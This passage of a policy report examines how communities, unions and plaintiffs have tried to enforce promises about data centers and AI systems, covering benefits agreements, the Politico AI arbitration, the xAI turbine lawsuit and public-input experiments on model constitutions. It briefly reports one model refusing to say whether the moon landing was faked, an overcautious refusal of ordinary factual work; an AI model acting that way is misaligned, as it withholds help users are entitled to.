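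The order also bars agencies under the governor from signing non-disclosure agreements about data centers. Local officials may still sign them, as DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Executive Order establishes state compliance framework for data center development* (2026) notes, even though they would negotiate the benefits agreement.

### Mandates and moratoriums in other states

New York has gone further by pausing new data center construction for a year. A statewide pause prevents a company from threatening to move to another town in the state. It also gives local governments time to write zoning rules before a developer applies. But it doesn't settle what terms will apply after it ends, and a company with sites in other states can build there instead.

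Michigan state senators proposed bills in June 2026 that would require a benefits agreement before a local government could approve zoning for a data center. Communities would then negotiate when they have the most leverage. But a rule that applied only to ordinary zoning approvals might not cover a case like Saline's, where Related got permission to build through a court settlement after the township had refused to rezone the land.

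Illinois' proposed POWER Act would let a developer sign a benefits agreement with either a coalition of community organizations or an advisory board formed by the municipal government. The coalition option is closer to the original model of these agreements, but a board would be easier to set up in a town with few organized groups. However, officials who wanted the project could choose agreeable board members. Residents have made that complaint about Detroit's councils.

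The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says most of its members already invest voluntarily in the places where they build. Brad Tietz, who handles its government affairs in the Midwest, told Cheuk that a company might spend 10 or 12 months negotiating over a project that then fails. A deadline and an arbitrator could reduce that risk, as they do for Inuit agreements in Nunavut. But the mandate would give residents little leverage if the company could wait out the deadline and build without a deal.

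### Whether a community can come out ahead

Some supporters see benefits agreements as a fallback. Abre' Conner of the civil rights group NAACP told Cheuk that campaigners had learned they couldn't stop every data center, and that an agreement could help where a project was inevitable. But a community has the least to bargain with when it can't stop a project, so agreements are likely to be strongest where refusal is still possible. Many residents in those places would rather refuse. Meagan Niebler of Fair Shake said more communities now want to stop data centers than make a deal.

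LeRoy's doubts carry weight because Good Jobs First co-published the first manual on benefits agreements 25 years ago. He fears that data center companies will use the agreements to make bad deals look better. He writes that states lose between 52 and 91 cents of every dollar they give data centers in tax breaks, and that Georgia alone is losing $2.5 billion this year. He would first have states end their sales tax exemptions, collect full property taxes and stop other customers from paying for data centers' electricity supply. He would turn to local benefits such as hiring and noise control only after that.

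His strongest point is that many of the costs fall outside the town that signs. A township can bargain over noise at its border, but it can't set electricity rates for the region or restore a state's lost sales tax. Saline's settlement paid for local fire services but committed the township to a tax break that mostly affects schools and the county.

LeRoy's order of reform is harder to follow in a town where a company has already applied to build. The town's officials can't wait for the legislature to rewrite the tax code. If they negotiate nothing, they may get the data center without a noise limit or any money for the fire department. They can at least avoid promising future tax breaks or zoning protection whose cost they can't yet estimate.

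## Court and arbitration cases in which someone tried to enforce

A right to sue gives a community power only if the company expects a judge to uphold it. Neither side has much precedent for predicting whether a judge would enforce a CBA. No published American decision appears to have ordered a project developer to keep a CBA promise in a suit brought by a coalition. In the closest cases, either the defendant was a public official or the winner was a union.

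### Lawsuits over benefits agreements

Boston charges developers "linkage fees" to offset the effects of their buildings. Several leading politicians, including a city council president and two state legislators, signed a deal on how much of this money South Boston would get. Mayor Thomas Menino backed out after other neighborhoods complained that South Boston was receiving most of it. A neighborhood trust sued him and lost because the judge found that the deal was not a binding contract, according to GlobeSt's *Lawsuit Against Mayor Over Linkage Deal Thrown Out of Court* (2001).

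A Detroit coalition sued to enforce the city's benefits ordinance rather than an agreement. Sugar Law Center's *State Fairgrounds Development Coalition files lawsuit against City of Detroit* (2022) summarizes the coalition's claim that the city was trying to evade the ordinance in its land deal with Amazon. Amazon built its distribution center anyway, and even a victory would not have given residents a contract they could enforce.

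A lawsuit or the threat of one can also produce a new promise, which may be just as weak. A 2021 settlement over Aggie Square, a University of California project in Sacramento, required the city to "endeavor to bring forward" a benefits ordinance, which the city could do without passing one. The City of Sacramento's *Community Benefits Ordinance* shows that staff had drafted a detailed framework by late September 2022.

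The clearest win came in New Haven, Connecticut. In 2006 Yale-New Haven Hospital agreed to a package of community benefits to get approval for a cancer center. It also agreed to rules for a fair union election among its staff. An arbitrator later found that managers had broken the election rules by making employees attend anti-union meetings. In 2007 she ordered the hospital to pay about $4.5 million, split between the union and the workers. Only the union's part of the deal, which had its own arbitrator, was successfully enforced.

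Organizations with a direct stake in a project are more willing to sue. In Los Angeles, two nonprofits signed a development agreement with the city in 2022 to build 120 affordable homes on a parking lot near Venice Beach. Four years later the lot was unchanged, and they are suing for breach of contract. Their lawyers, who are working for free, describe the case in Venable's *Legal Battle in Los Angeles* (2026). In Oakland, a company won a ruling that the city had wrongly abandoned a 66-year lease for a port terminal after residents objected that the terminal might ship coal. An appeals panel upheld the ruling, Legal Newsline reports. Courts will therefore enforce long, politically unpopular development contracts, including against a community's wishes.

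### Why coalitions rarely sue

Lawsuits may be rare because companies mostly keep the promises a court could enforce. The developer of the Los Angeles entertainment district, for example, paid what it owed for parks. But the coalition also didn't sue over the missing wage reports, so a lack of lawsuits is poor evidence that a company has complied.

Another explanation is that the parties settle, as they did in Los Angeles over the dormitory rooms. A settlement leaves no ruling for the next coalition to cite, and if the benefits agreement sends disputes to private arbitration, outsiders may never learn of them.

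Often, though, the people harmed by a breach can't sue, or the body that can sue prefers not to. At Atlantic Yards in Brooklyn, neighborhood groups threatened a fair housing lawsuit in 2014 and won a May 2025 deadline for the project's affordable homes, with damages of $2,000 a month for each home the developer failed to finish. The deadline passed with 876 homes unbuilt, so the damages should have been about $1.75 million a month. The state had the right to collect them but did not start collecting, because it was trying to save the stalled project. Lancaster's data center agreement carries the same risk, because only the city can enforce it against the companies.

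All three explanations are probably true of some agreements. The last matters most for anyone drafting a new agreement, because it is the one better drafting can fix.

### The Politico arbitration

Labor contracts have a fuller record, and some regulate AI directly. The PEN Guild, a union of journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI that Politico uses in newsgathering must meet the newsroom's ethical standards and have human oversight.

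The dispute concerned two products. The first, "Live Summaries", generated running coverage of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024. The second, Capitol AI Report-Builder, launched in March 2025 and wrote reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to the journalists' articles.

*PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (NewsGuild, 2025) gives the union's list of specific errors. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's own style guide bars. Editors quietly removed mistakes instead of publishing corrections. The report builder generated a claim that *Roe v. Wade* was still law and made up lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

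The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the arbitrator heard the case in July 2025 and ruled for the union that November. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that:

- Politico had introduced both products without the required notice or bargaining
- the summaries had appeared prominently on the homepage with no human editing, and nobody had corrected their errors
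- the report builder had published work containing "glaring errors" without any editorial review

He accepted that AI would be better if only speed mattered, but wrote that on accuracy and accountability, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

This account of the ruling comes from the winning side, but management did not dispute it when it had the chance. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reprints a statement in which Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would follow through on it.

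The two sides then negotiated over the remedy for months. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to bring back the live summaries (NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*). People outside management thus stopped a company's use of an AI system by enforcing a contract, something none of the data center agreements would let people do. Politico's agreement came 21 months after the first grievances, and the report builder seems to have stayed available for about 14 months after its launch.

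Readers benefited from the shutdown but had no part in it. If the arbitrator had ruled against the union, a lobbyist whom the report builder had described inaccurately could not have used the contract to object.

### Writers and actors

The best-known AI clauses came from two Hollywood strikes in 2023. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, struck for 118.

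Under the writers' 2023 contract, a studio can't treat text from an AI system as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts and similar work. This protects writers' pay and credit. For example, if a studio gives a writer an AI-generated draft to fix, it must disclose that AI generated the draft, and the draft can't reduce the writer's credit. A writer may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require it. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and the union reserved the right to argue that they may not.

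The actors' contract deals mainly with digital copies of actors. A studio that wants to scan an actor on the job must generally give 48 hours' notice and get the actor's consent to a reasonably specific description of how it will use the copy. If the studio uses the copy in scenes the actor could have played, it must pay for the days the actor would have worked. It also needs consent to build a copy from old footage. If it wants to use a wholly artificial character in a role that a human would otherwise have played, it must notify the union and bargain over payment.

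That last clause is much weaker than the consent rules because it requires a studio to bargain with the union but not to reach an agreement. The studio could listen to the union, reject its price and use the artificial character.

Both contracts ran out in 2026, and both unions renewed them. Short contracts are useful when technology changes this quickly. Writers and actors could renegotiate the AI terms after about three years, whereas Lancaster's agreement with its data center companies lasts 20 years.

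Neither union appears to have won a published arbitration ruling under its 2023 AI clauses. In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces bargaining law, over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, the character's original voice, had agreed to its use. The union alleged that the game company had replaced union members' work without bargaining first. The charge arose under a separate video game contract, but it shows a limit of individual consent, because one performer's estate can approve a copy that takes work from many other people.

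### What unions have that neighbors lack

American labor law settles who speaks for workers, a question that community benefits agreements (CBAs) usually leave open for communities. If most workers in a unit choose a union, it represents all of them, and the employer must bargain with it in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions. The employer can't choose to bargain with a friendlier group instead, as a project developer can. It also can't dominate or finance the union. The same law would prohibit many company advisory councils if it covered them.

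Union dues pay for enforcement. The PEN Guild represents fewer than 300 journalists, but it belongs to a national union of about 27,000 members, and its regional branch has its own general counsel. The groups at the Stillwater mines had to bargain for similar support.

A union commonly promises not to strike while a contract is in force, and in return it gets arbitration of disputes over what the contract means. Courts usually defer to the arbitrator's interpretation. When the contract expires, the union can strike again. A coalition that signs a CBA, by contrast, permanently gives up its power to delay the project and may not get arbitration in return.

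Few people can use this route, since only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights* cites a survey that found only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, though another 41% said they would join if they could. The article also reports concern that President Trump's changes at the labor board have weakened an agency that was already short of money and staff.

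Even a strong union bargains for its own members. Journalists care about accuracy because their reputations depend on it, so at Politico their interests matched those of readers. A rental company's staff may not object to software that rejects tenants, especially if it saves them work. And tenants can't form a union that the software's maker must recognize.

### Suing under surveillance laws

A statute can give rights to people who have signed no agreement and belong to no organization. Oakland's surveillance ordinance lets any person ask a court to stop a violation. Anyone the city has surveilled unlawfully can also recover at least $1,000 or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater, and a successful plaintiff can recover legal fees. A driver whose license plate was misread can therefore go to court without proving how much money she lost.

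The people who have used these rights are mostly specialists. Brian Hofer, who long chaired Oakland's privacy commission, knew the rules and records far better than an ordinary driver could. He sued the city in 2021 over the police department's handling of license plate readers. In November 2025 his nonprofit, Secure Justice, sued again, alleging that police had let federal agencies obtain plate data in breach of state law and city policy. Neither case appears to have produced a judgment that settles the ordinance's scope.

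In San Francisco, a case under a similar law did reach a ruling. Three activists sued because police had watched the 2020 racial justice protests through a business district's cameras without the Board of Supervisors' approval. In 2022 a judge ruled for the city because the law allowed departments to go on using technology they already had, and the police had briefly used the same cameras during the 2019 Pride parade. That one exemption was enough to defeat the claim, so San Diego's later exemptions could defeat claims there too.

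### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

The most important current test of residents' right to sue over AI infrastructure is a Clean Air Act case in Mississippi. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, powers its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis partly with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven. In April 2026 the NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary had installed and run 27 turbines without an air permit.

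The plant is half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a case page by Earthjustice, one of the two groups representing the plaintiffs. The page puts the plant's potential emissions at more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. The plaintiffs want the court to halt the unpermitted turbines, order the best available pollution controls and impose a penalty for each day of violation. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI had earlier run turbines without permits near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood of Memphis less than ten miles away.

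The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter, usually after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the same violation in court. Plaintiffs don't need a contract, so they don't have to show that a company meant to benefit them. Penalties go mainly to the US Treasury rather than to neighbors, but a judge can make the polluter pay the plaintiffs' legal fees.

xAI argued that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members and that enforcing air standards was primarily the states' job (Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)). It also called the turbines "mobile" and therefore exempt from permits.

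In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case in order to end it. It said the lawsuit threatened national security because the military uses Grok, xAI's model. It also relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that lets the government dismiss certain fraud suits whistleblowers bring in its name. The NAACP replied that the fraud law is worded differently and that those suits belong to the government in a way this one does not. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* sets out both positions.

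The government also asked a federal appeals court for a pause. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that xAI supported the request with a brief stating that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in a current conflict. The article also says the plant grew from 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 to 57 by June 2026.

In October 2026, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department take part in the case but held that it could not end the case on its own (The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026)). On October 30 she refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she found that the NAACP had a right to sue under the Act and that the turbines did not count as mobile under Mississippi's air quality plan. She also rejected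 the constitutional objection, because citizens who sue for harm to themselves "are not exercising the federal government's executive power".

These rulings let the case continue, but they do not decide whether xAI has to pay or stop anything. The court had scheduled an August hearing on whether to halt the turbines during the case, but by early November there was still no reported decision. By then, neighbors had lived beside the turbines for more than a year. They have brought a separate proposed class action over the plant's noise, and xAI and SpaceX want a judge to dismiss several of its claims (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

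If a higher court accepted the Justice Department's argument, residents could enforce the Clean Air Act only while the president's officials didn't object. This is becoming more important because in June the head of the Environmental Protection Agency ruled out national environmental standards aimed at AI. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities* (2026) warned data center companies to expect more citizen suits as a result.

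The NAACP's suit concerns siting. It could clean up or shut down the turbines, but it gives nobody a say over what Grok does.

### When a statute reaches the AI system itself

Other statutes do cover how an AI system treats people. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts renter with a housing voucher, lost an apartment after SafeRent's software gave her a low score. She and others sued under fair housing and consumer protection laws. In a 2024 settlement, SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring applicants with vouchers for five years unless outside experts validated the scores. The settlement was close to what the rejected tenant in the earlier example would need, but it did not get Louis the apartment.

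Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs it copied from the internet. Almost none of the people in the photographs had ever used Clearview's product. Illinois law forbids companies to collect people's faceprints without their consent and lets those people sue. In 2022 Clearview settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop selling access to the database to most private companies nationwide.

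Both cases depended on a duty that legislators had already written into law. If a harmful system breaks no statute, plaintiffs cannot sue on that basis and would need a contract that creates the duty.

### Which disputes reach a ruling

Anyone who counted wins and losses in these cases would get a misleading picture of how well such rights work. Lawyers and economists have known why since a 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein. Suppose a community would receive an amount J if it won. It thinks its chance of winning is p, while the company thinks it is q, and their legal costs are C and D. The community will accept any settlement above pJ − C, and the company will pay up to qJ + D. No settlement can satisfy both of them if:

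(p − q) × J > C + D

With $1 million at stake and legal costs of $150,000 on each side, the two sides have reason to go to trial instead of settling only if the community rates its chances of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the company does. That is unlikely when the breach is obvious. If a company promised a park by June and there is no park, both sides will expect the same result and have good reason to settle. Rulings therefore tend to come from disputes in which the facts or the law were unclear.

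The formula includes only the money at stake in one case. xAI and the NAACP both care about the precedent, which makes them more willing to keep litigating. The formula also assumes a plaintiff who can afford to sue and has the legal right to. Many people with a real grievance don't meet both conditions.

Publicity also skews which cases are known. Arbitration is normally private, and the Politico ruling became well known because the union that won it sent out press releases. A union that loses a case over an AI clause has little reason to publicize it, and the employer that wins may prefer not to. A fairer test would start with every grievance filed under an AI clause, including those that unions withdrew, settled or lost, and record whether the employer changed the system.

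## Experiments and surveys on public input into AI behavior

Politico's journalists could stop an AI product because their contract let them go to an arbitrator. Since 2023, a few AI developers have asked the public how AI models should behave, without giving them any comparable right. The results show that a developer can use public input to make measurable changes to a model, but not that it would have to act on input it disliked.

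### How Collective Constitutional AI worked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, had a sample of Americans write principles for a chatbot. The two organizations used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. During training, a model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices shape how the finished chatbot behaves.

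For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilot runs without that filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's. The team supplied 21 examples, and each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that it thought a constitution could not fulfill, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

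A simple majority vote could have let a large group outvote a smaller one. To prevent this, the team sorted participants by their voting patterns, which produced two groups, one almost twice the size of the other. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of each group would agree:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.67. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. About 86% of all participants support each statement, but only the second would have made it into the constitution, because the cutoff was 0.723.

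The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas. It chose that number only because Anthropic's own constitution had 95, which would make the two documents comparable. Researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Finally, the team trained two models, one on the public's constitution and one on the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. The training was otherwise identical, so the team could attribute differences in behavior to the constitutions.

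### What changed in the model

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
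| School math, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rating points | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rating points | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The ratings come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better response. A 22-point gap means raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time, so Anthropic's constitution has a slight advantage on harmlessness. The bias test checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes when it doesn't have enough information to answer a question. The public model's improvement was comparatively large on disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility.

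The models also handled controversy differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model more often declined to give an opinion on political questions, so its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of the views of Americans, from very conservative to very liberal.

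This is good evidence that changing a constitution changes a model, but weaker evidence that public participation improves one, because Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles about objectivity themselves. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow a specific principle.

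The participants had no say over Anthropic's products, which continued to use the company's own constitution. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights to that constitution and credited this research. One idea from the public reached a widely used product, but Anthropic chose which one. A company can also decide where its constitution applies. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, quotes Anthropic's statement to TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

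Other research has since used the public constitution as a benchmark. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests a way of training models on ratings from a group that resembles US adults. The researchers had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers against each of the constitution's 75 clauses. This method is cheap and repeatable, but the rankings depend on GPT-5.2's interpretation of the clauses, which may differ from that of the people who wrote them.

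### OpenAI's collective alignment

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge specific responses rather than write general rules. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking.

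The company then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' views, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and some of the agreement could come from that training.

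Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. The company turned down a request to allow more political content tailored to particular people and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

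OpenAI refused tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. That concern is reasonable, and it shows that a company can override public input to protect people who never use its product. Someone ranking four responses to one prompt may not think about the voters who would receive thousands of such messages. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so they had no chance to consider this risk and respond to it.

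In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to record why people preferred one response to another, using criteria that the same participants had written or rated for each prompt. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Under the short list, the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging men-only job ads. The participants were protecting job applicants who would never see the conversation. They had also favored a clear moral objection and a neutral, nonjudgmental tone, but neither made the short list.

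Hitzig and colleagues checked the criteria on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons, so they predict a group's preferences better than an individual's.

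This work produced a way to measure the gap between a model and the people surveyed, but it does not require OpenAI to close that gap. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. The company's staff still decide what goes into the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

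### Deliberation and disagreement

Neither company had participants discuss the issues with each other. In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab had 503 people from the United States and India discuss AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Participants talked in small groups online, questioned experts and read briefing materials that outside groups had checked for balance. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project.

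According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. A company could build both features, but the announcement doesn't mention that any of the six companies committed to doing so. The lab planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

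Discussion may not produce agreement, and a constitution made only of popular statements doesn't show what people still dispute. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined and revising the document over time. This would help outsiders notice when a developer had picked a side, but it would not give them the power to reverse that choice.

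None of these projects tests whether public input can bind a company against its interest. A test would require a company to promise in advance to follow the result and then receive one that cost it money. Meta's Oversight Board comes closer, but only for individual posts and accounts. The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped run the 2023 experiment, writes in *Democracy and AI* that oversight exists in principle but "usable leverage remains limited".

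Most developers have no suitable document for the public to amend. The Institute for Law & AI counts only Anthropic and OpenAI as publishing stand-alone statements of the values they train into their models. One proposal in Tech Policy Press would let randomly chosen citizens select acceptable constitutions and require developers to adopt one to receive federal contracts.

### How much power participants have had

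Reviews of the wider field suggest that these limits are typical. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several of these reviews. In 2023, Corbett and colleagues applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and found that most projects informed or consulted people instead of sharing control with them. The experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI would also count as consultation.

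Timing is another weakness. Delgado and colleagues (2023) analyzed published projects, interviewed AI researchers and practitioners, and found that most projects brought participants in after the main design decisions. By then, people can suggest a better explanation for a rejected rental application, but it may be too late to ask whether software should score applicants at all.

One exception is a 2020 project on machine translation for more than 30 African languages, which let people without formal training help create the data and do the research. They were building the technology, a larger role than answering a company's questions. But a rejected tenant usually can't replace the landlord's software the way translation volunteers can start their own project.

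Paying participants doesn't necessarily give them a lasting stake either. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine a Vietnamese activist who labels photographs so that an image generator will depict her culture accurately. The company pays her once and then charges her community to use the improved model. Even people who never use the model could be worse off, because a textbook publisher might generate pictures instead of hiring Vietnamese advisers. The case is hypothetical but draws on the researchers' own experience of such projects.

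### The general public and the people harmed

A sample that represents the whole population will include few people harmed by any particular system. If tenant-screening software had wrongly rejected one adult in 200, a sample of 1,002 would include about five of them. Their votes could hardly affect the result, even if they understood the problem better than everyone else.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule. This description is partly unfair because the scoring method rejected statements that one of the two groups disliked. But the method protected only groups whose members voted alike across many statements. If 5% of people in each group objected to a rule because it would harm them, the rule would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and pass easily. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues more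 broadly that adding up everyone's preferences can favor majorities while leaving serious harm to a minority in place.

Recruitment rules can widen the gap between the people consulted and the people affected. The 2023 experiment excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, and OpenAI's excluded people who couldn't read English. Both rules had practical reasons, but an AI system can affect people in either group.

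Another approach starts with people who have been harmed. Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues (2024), in *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society*, define a community as the people who suffer most from AI's negative effects. Their workshop brought together 53 people, about half researchers and half advocates or members of affected communities. One participant described a problem that a national poll would be unlikely to uncover: a deaf woman could get updates about her place on a kidney transplant list only by phone.

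Participants also warned that researchers can treat community members as tokens or expect them to work for free. A small group like this can't show how common a problem is and may not represent everyone affected. It is better suited to finding harms and possible remedies, which researchers can then ask about in a larger survey.

Anthropic has suggested using its method to tailor models to specific communities. In November 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project introduced Community Models, which has a similar aim. Tailoring could work well for a community that uses its own model, but it would not help the rejected tenant, because the landlord chooses which model to use on her.

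### Do benefits or control change people's minds?

The Federation of American Scientists cites a national poll in which 70% of Americans opposed a data center nearby, nearly half of them "strongly". Some may object to any data center, while others might accept one with a strict noise limit or lower electricity bills, so the 70% figure doesn't measure support for either a ban or a benefits agreement.

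Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI and found that 64% feared it would cause job losses. The survey can't show which benefits or powers would make people more willing to accept AI, and surveying more people wouldn't show this either without different questions.

Better evidence comes from studies that vary what communities are offered, although the best-known one concerns nuclear waste. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of central Switzerland about a proposed storage site, and 50.8% said they would accept it in their community. Support fell to 24.6% when the economists asked the same people to suppose that the government would also pay each resident between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year.

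Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had weakened people's sense of civic duty. The effect may be smaller for data centers, since few people feel a duty to host a private company's computers. But the study suggests that a bigger community fund may not always win more support.

Evidence on control is less direct. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed 1,705 Americans nationwide who lived within five miles of a wind turbine. Those who thought the planning process had been fair tended to view the local turbines more favorably. But people who already liked the turbines may have been more likely to call the process fair, so the survey can't show that giving residents more control would have changed their minds.

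## What an enforceable agreement on an AI system would need

Anthropic and OpenAI could ignore the people they consulted because those people had nothing the companies needed. People who want a binding agreement about how an AI system behaves need leverage, and they usually can't get it by delaying a building permit.

### Leverage without a building site

Public contracts are the most promising source of leverage. Before a county signs, it can insist on testing, notice of updates and a right to stop using the system, and it can ask again at each renewal. But the people the system assesses would still have to win over officials, as opponents of San Diego's license plate readers had to. The county also loses leverage once it lets go of the staff who used to do the work, because it then depends on the supplier. Small counties can gain some leverage by acting together. Hundreds of public agencies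 share contract templates for buying AI through the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023.

Some AI systems need an operating permit even though they have no fixed site. In August 2023 a California regulator let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock, over objections from city officials who said the cars got in the way of fire crews. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the state's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks. The permit requirement let the state quickly take an AI system off the road, but San Francisco had no such power.

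Employees who have to work with a system can bargain over it, as Politico's journalists did. A county's caseworkers could demand the power to overrule a fraud flag, which would also protect claimants, but they could trade that demand away for better pay.

A community may hold data that an AI developer wants. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings it controls, and it licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori. This approach works when a developer can't easily get the data elsewhere. It would not help people who claim government benefits, because they must hand over their records to get paid.

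A state could also fund a county's AI system on the condition that the county tests it and gives affected people a role. But funding conditions can also discourage local control. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that local governments may lawfully decline federal funding conditions that impose algorithms on them. They would also let tenant councils and tribal governments authorize or reject algorithms in their own domains. Their argument, which draws on early modern Protestant political thought, is about what the Constitution should mean, so a tenant council could not rely on it as law today.

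### What European and American rules require

A legal duty to consult creates leverage if a court can cancel a decision that officials made without consulting. Indigenous peoples in Canada have that protection, but people affected by AI have much less under the European Union's AI Act or American federal policy.

*Article 27* of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk AI systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must list the groups likely to suffer harm, the specific risks, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints, and send the results to a national authority. The article doesn't require them to consult those groups. *Recital 96*, an explanatory passage in the Act, says only that organizations deploying these systems "could involve" representatives of affected people where appropriate.

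The network of European human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), called such involvement "essential" and urged the Commission to consult the public on the official questionnaire for these assessments. *Proposing PaFRIA* offers a participatory version of the assessment, but its use would be voluntary for deployers. The deployer also decides whether a change is big enough to require an update, so an agency could conclude that its old assessment still held after its supplier replaced the model.

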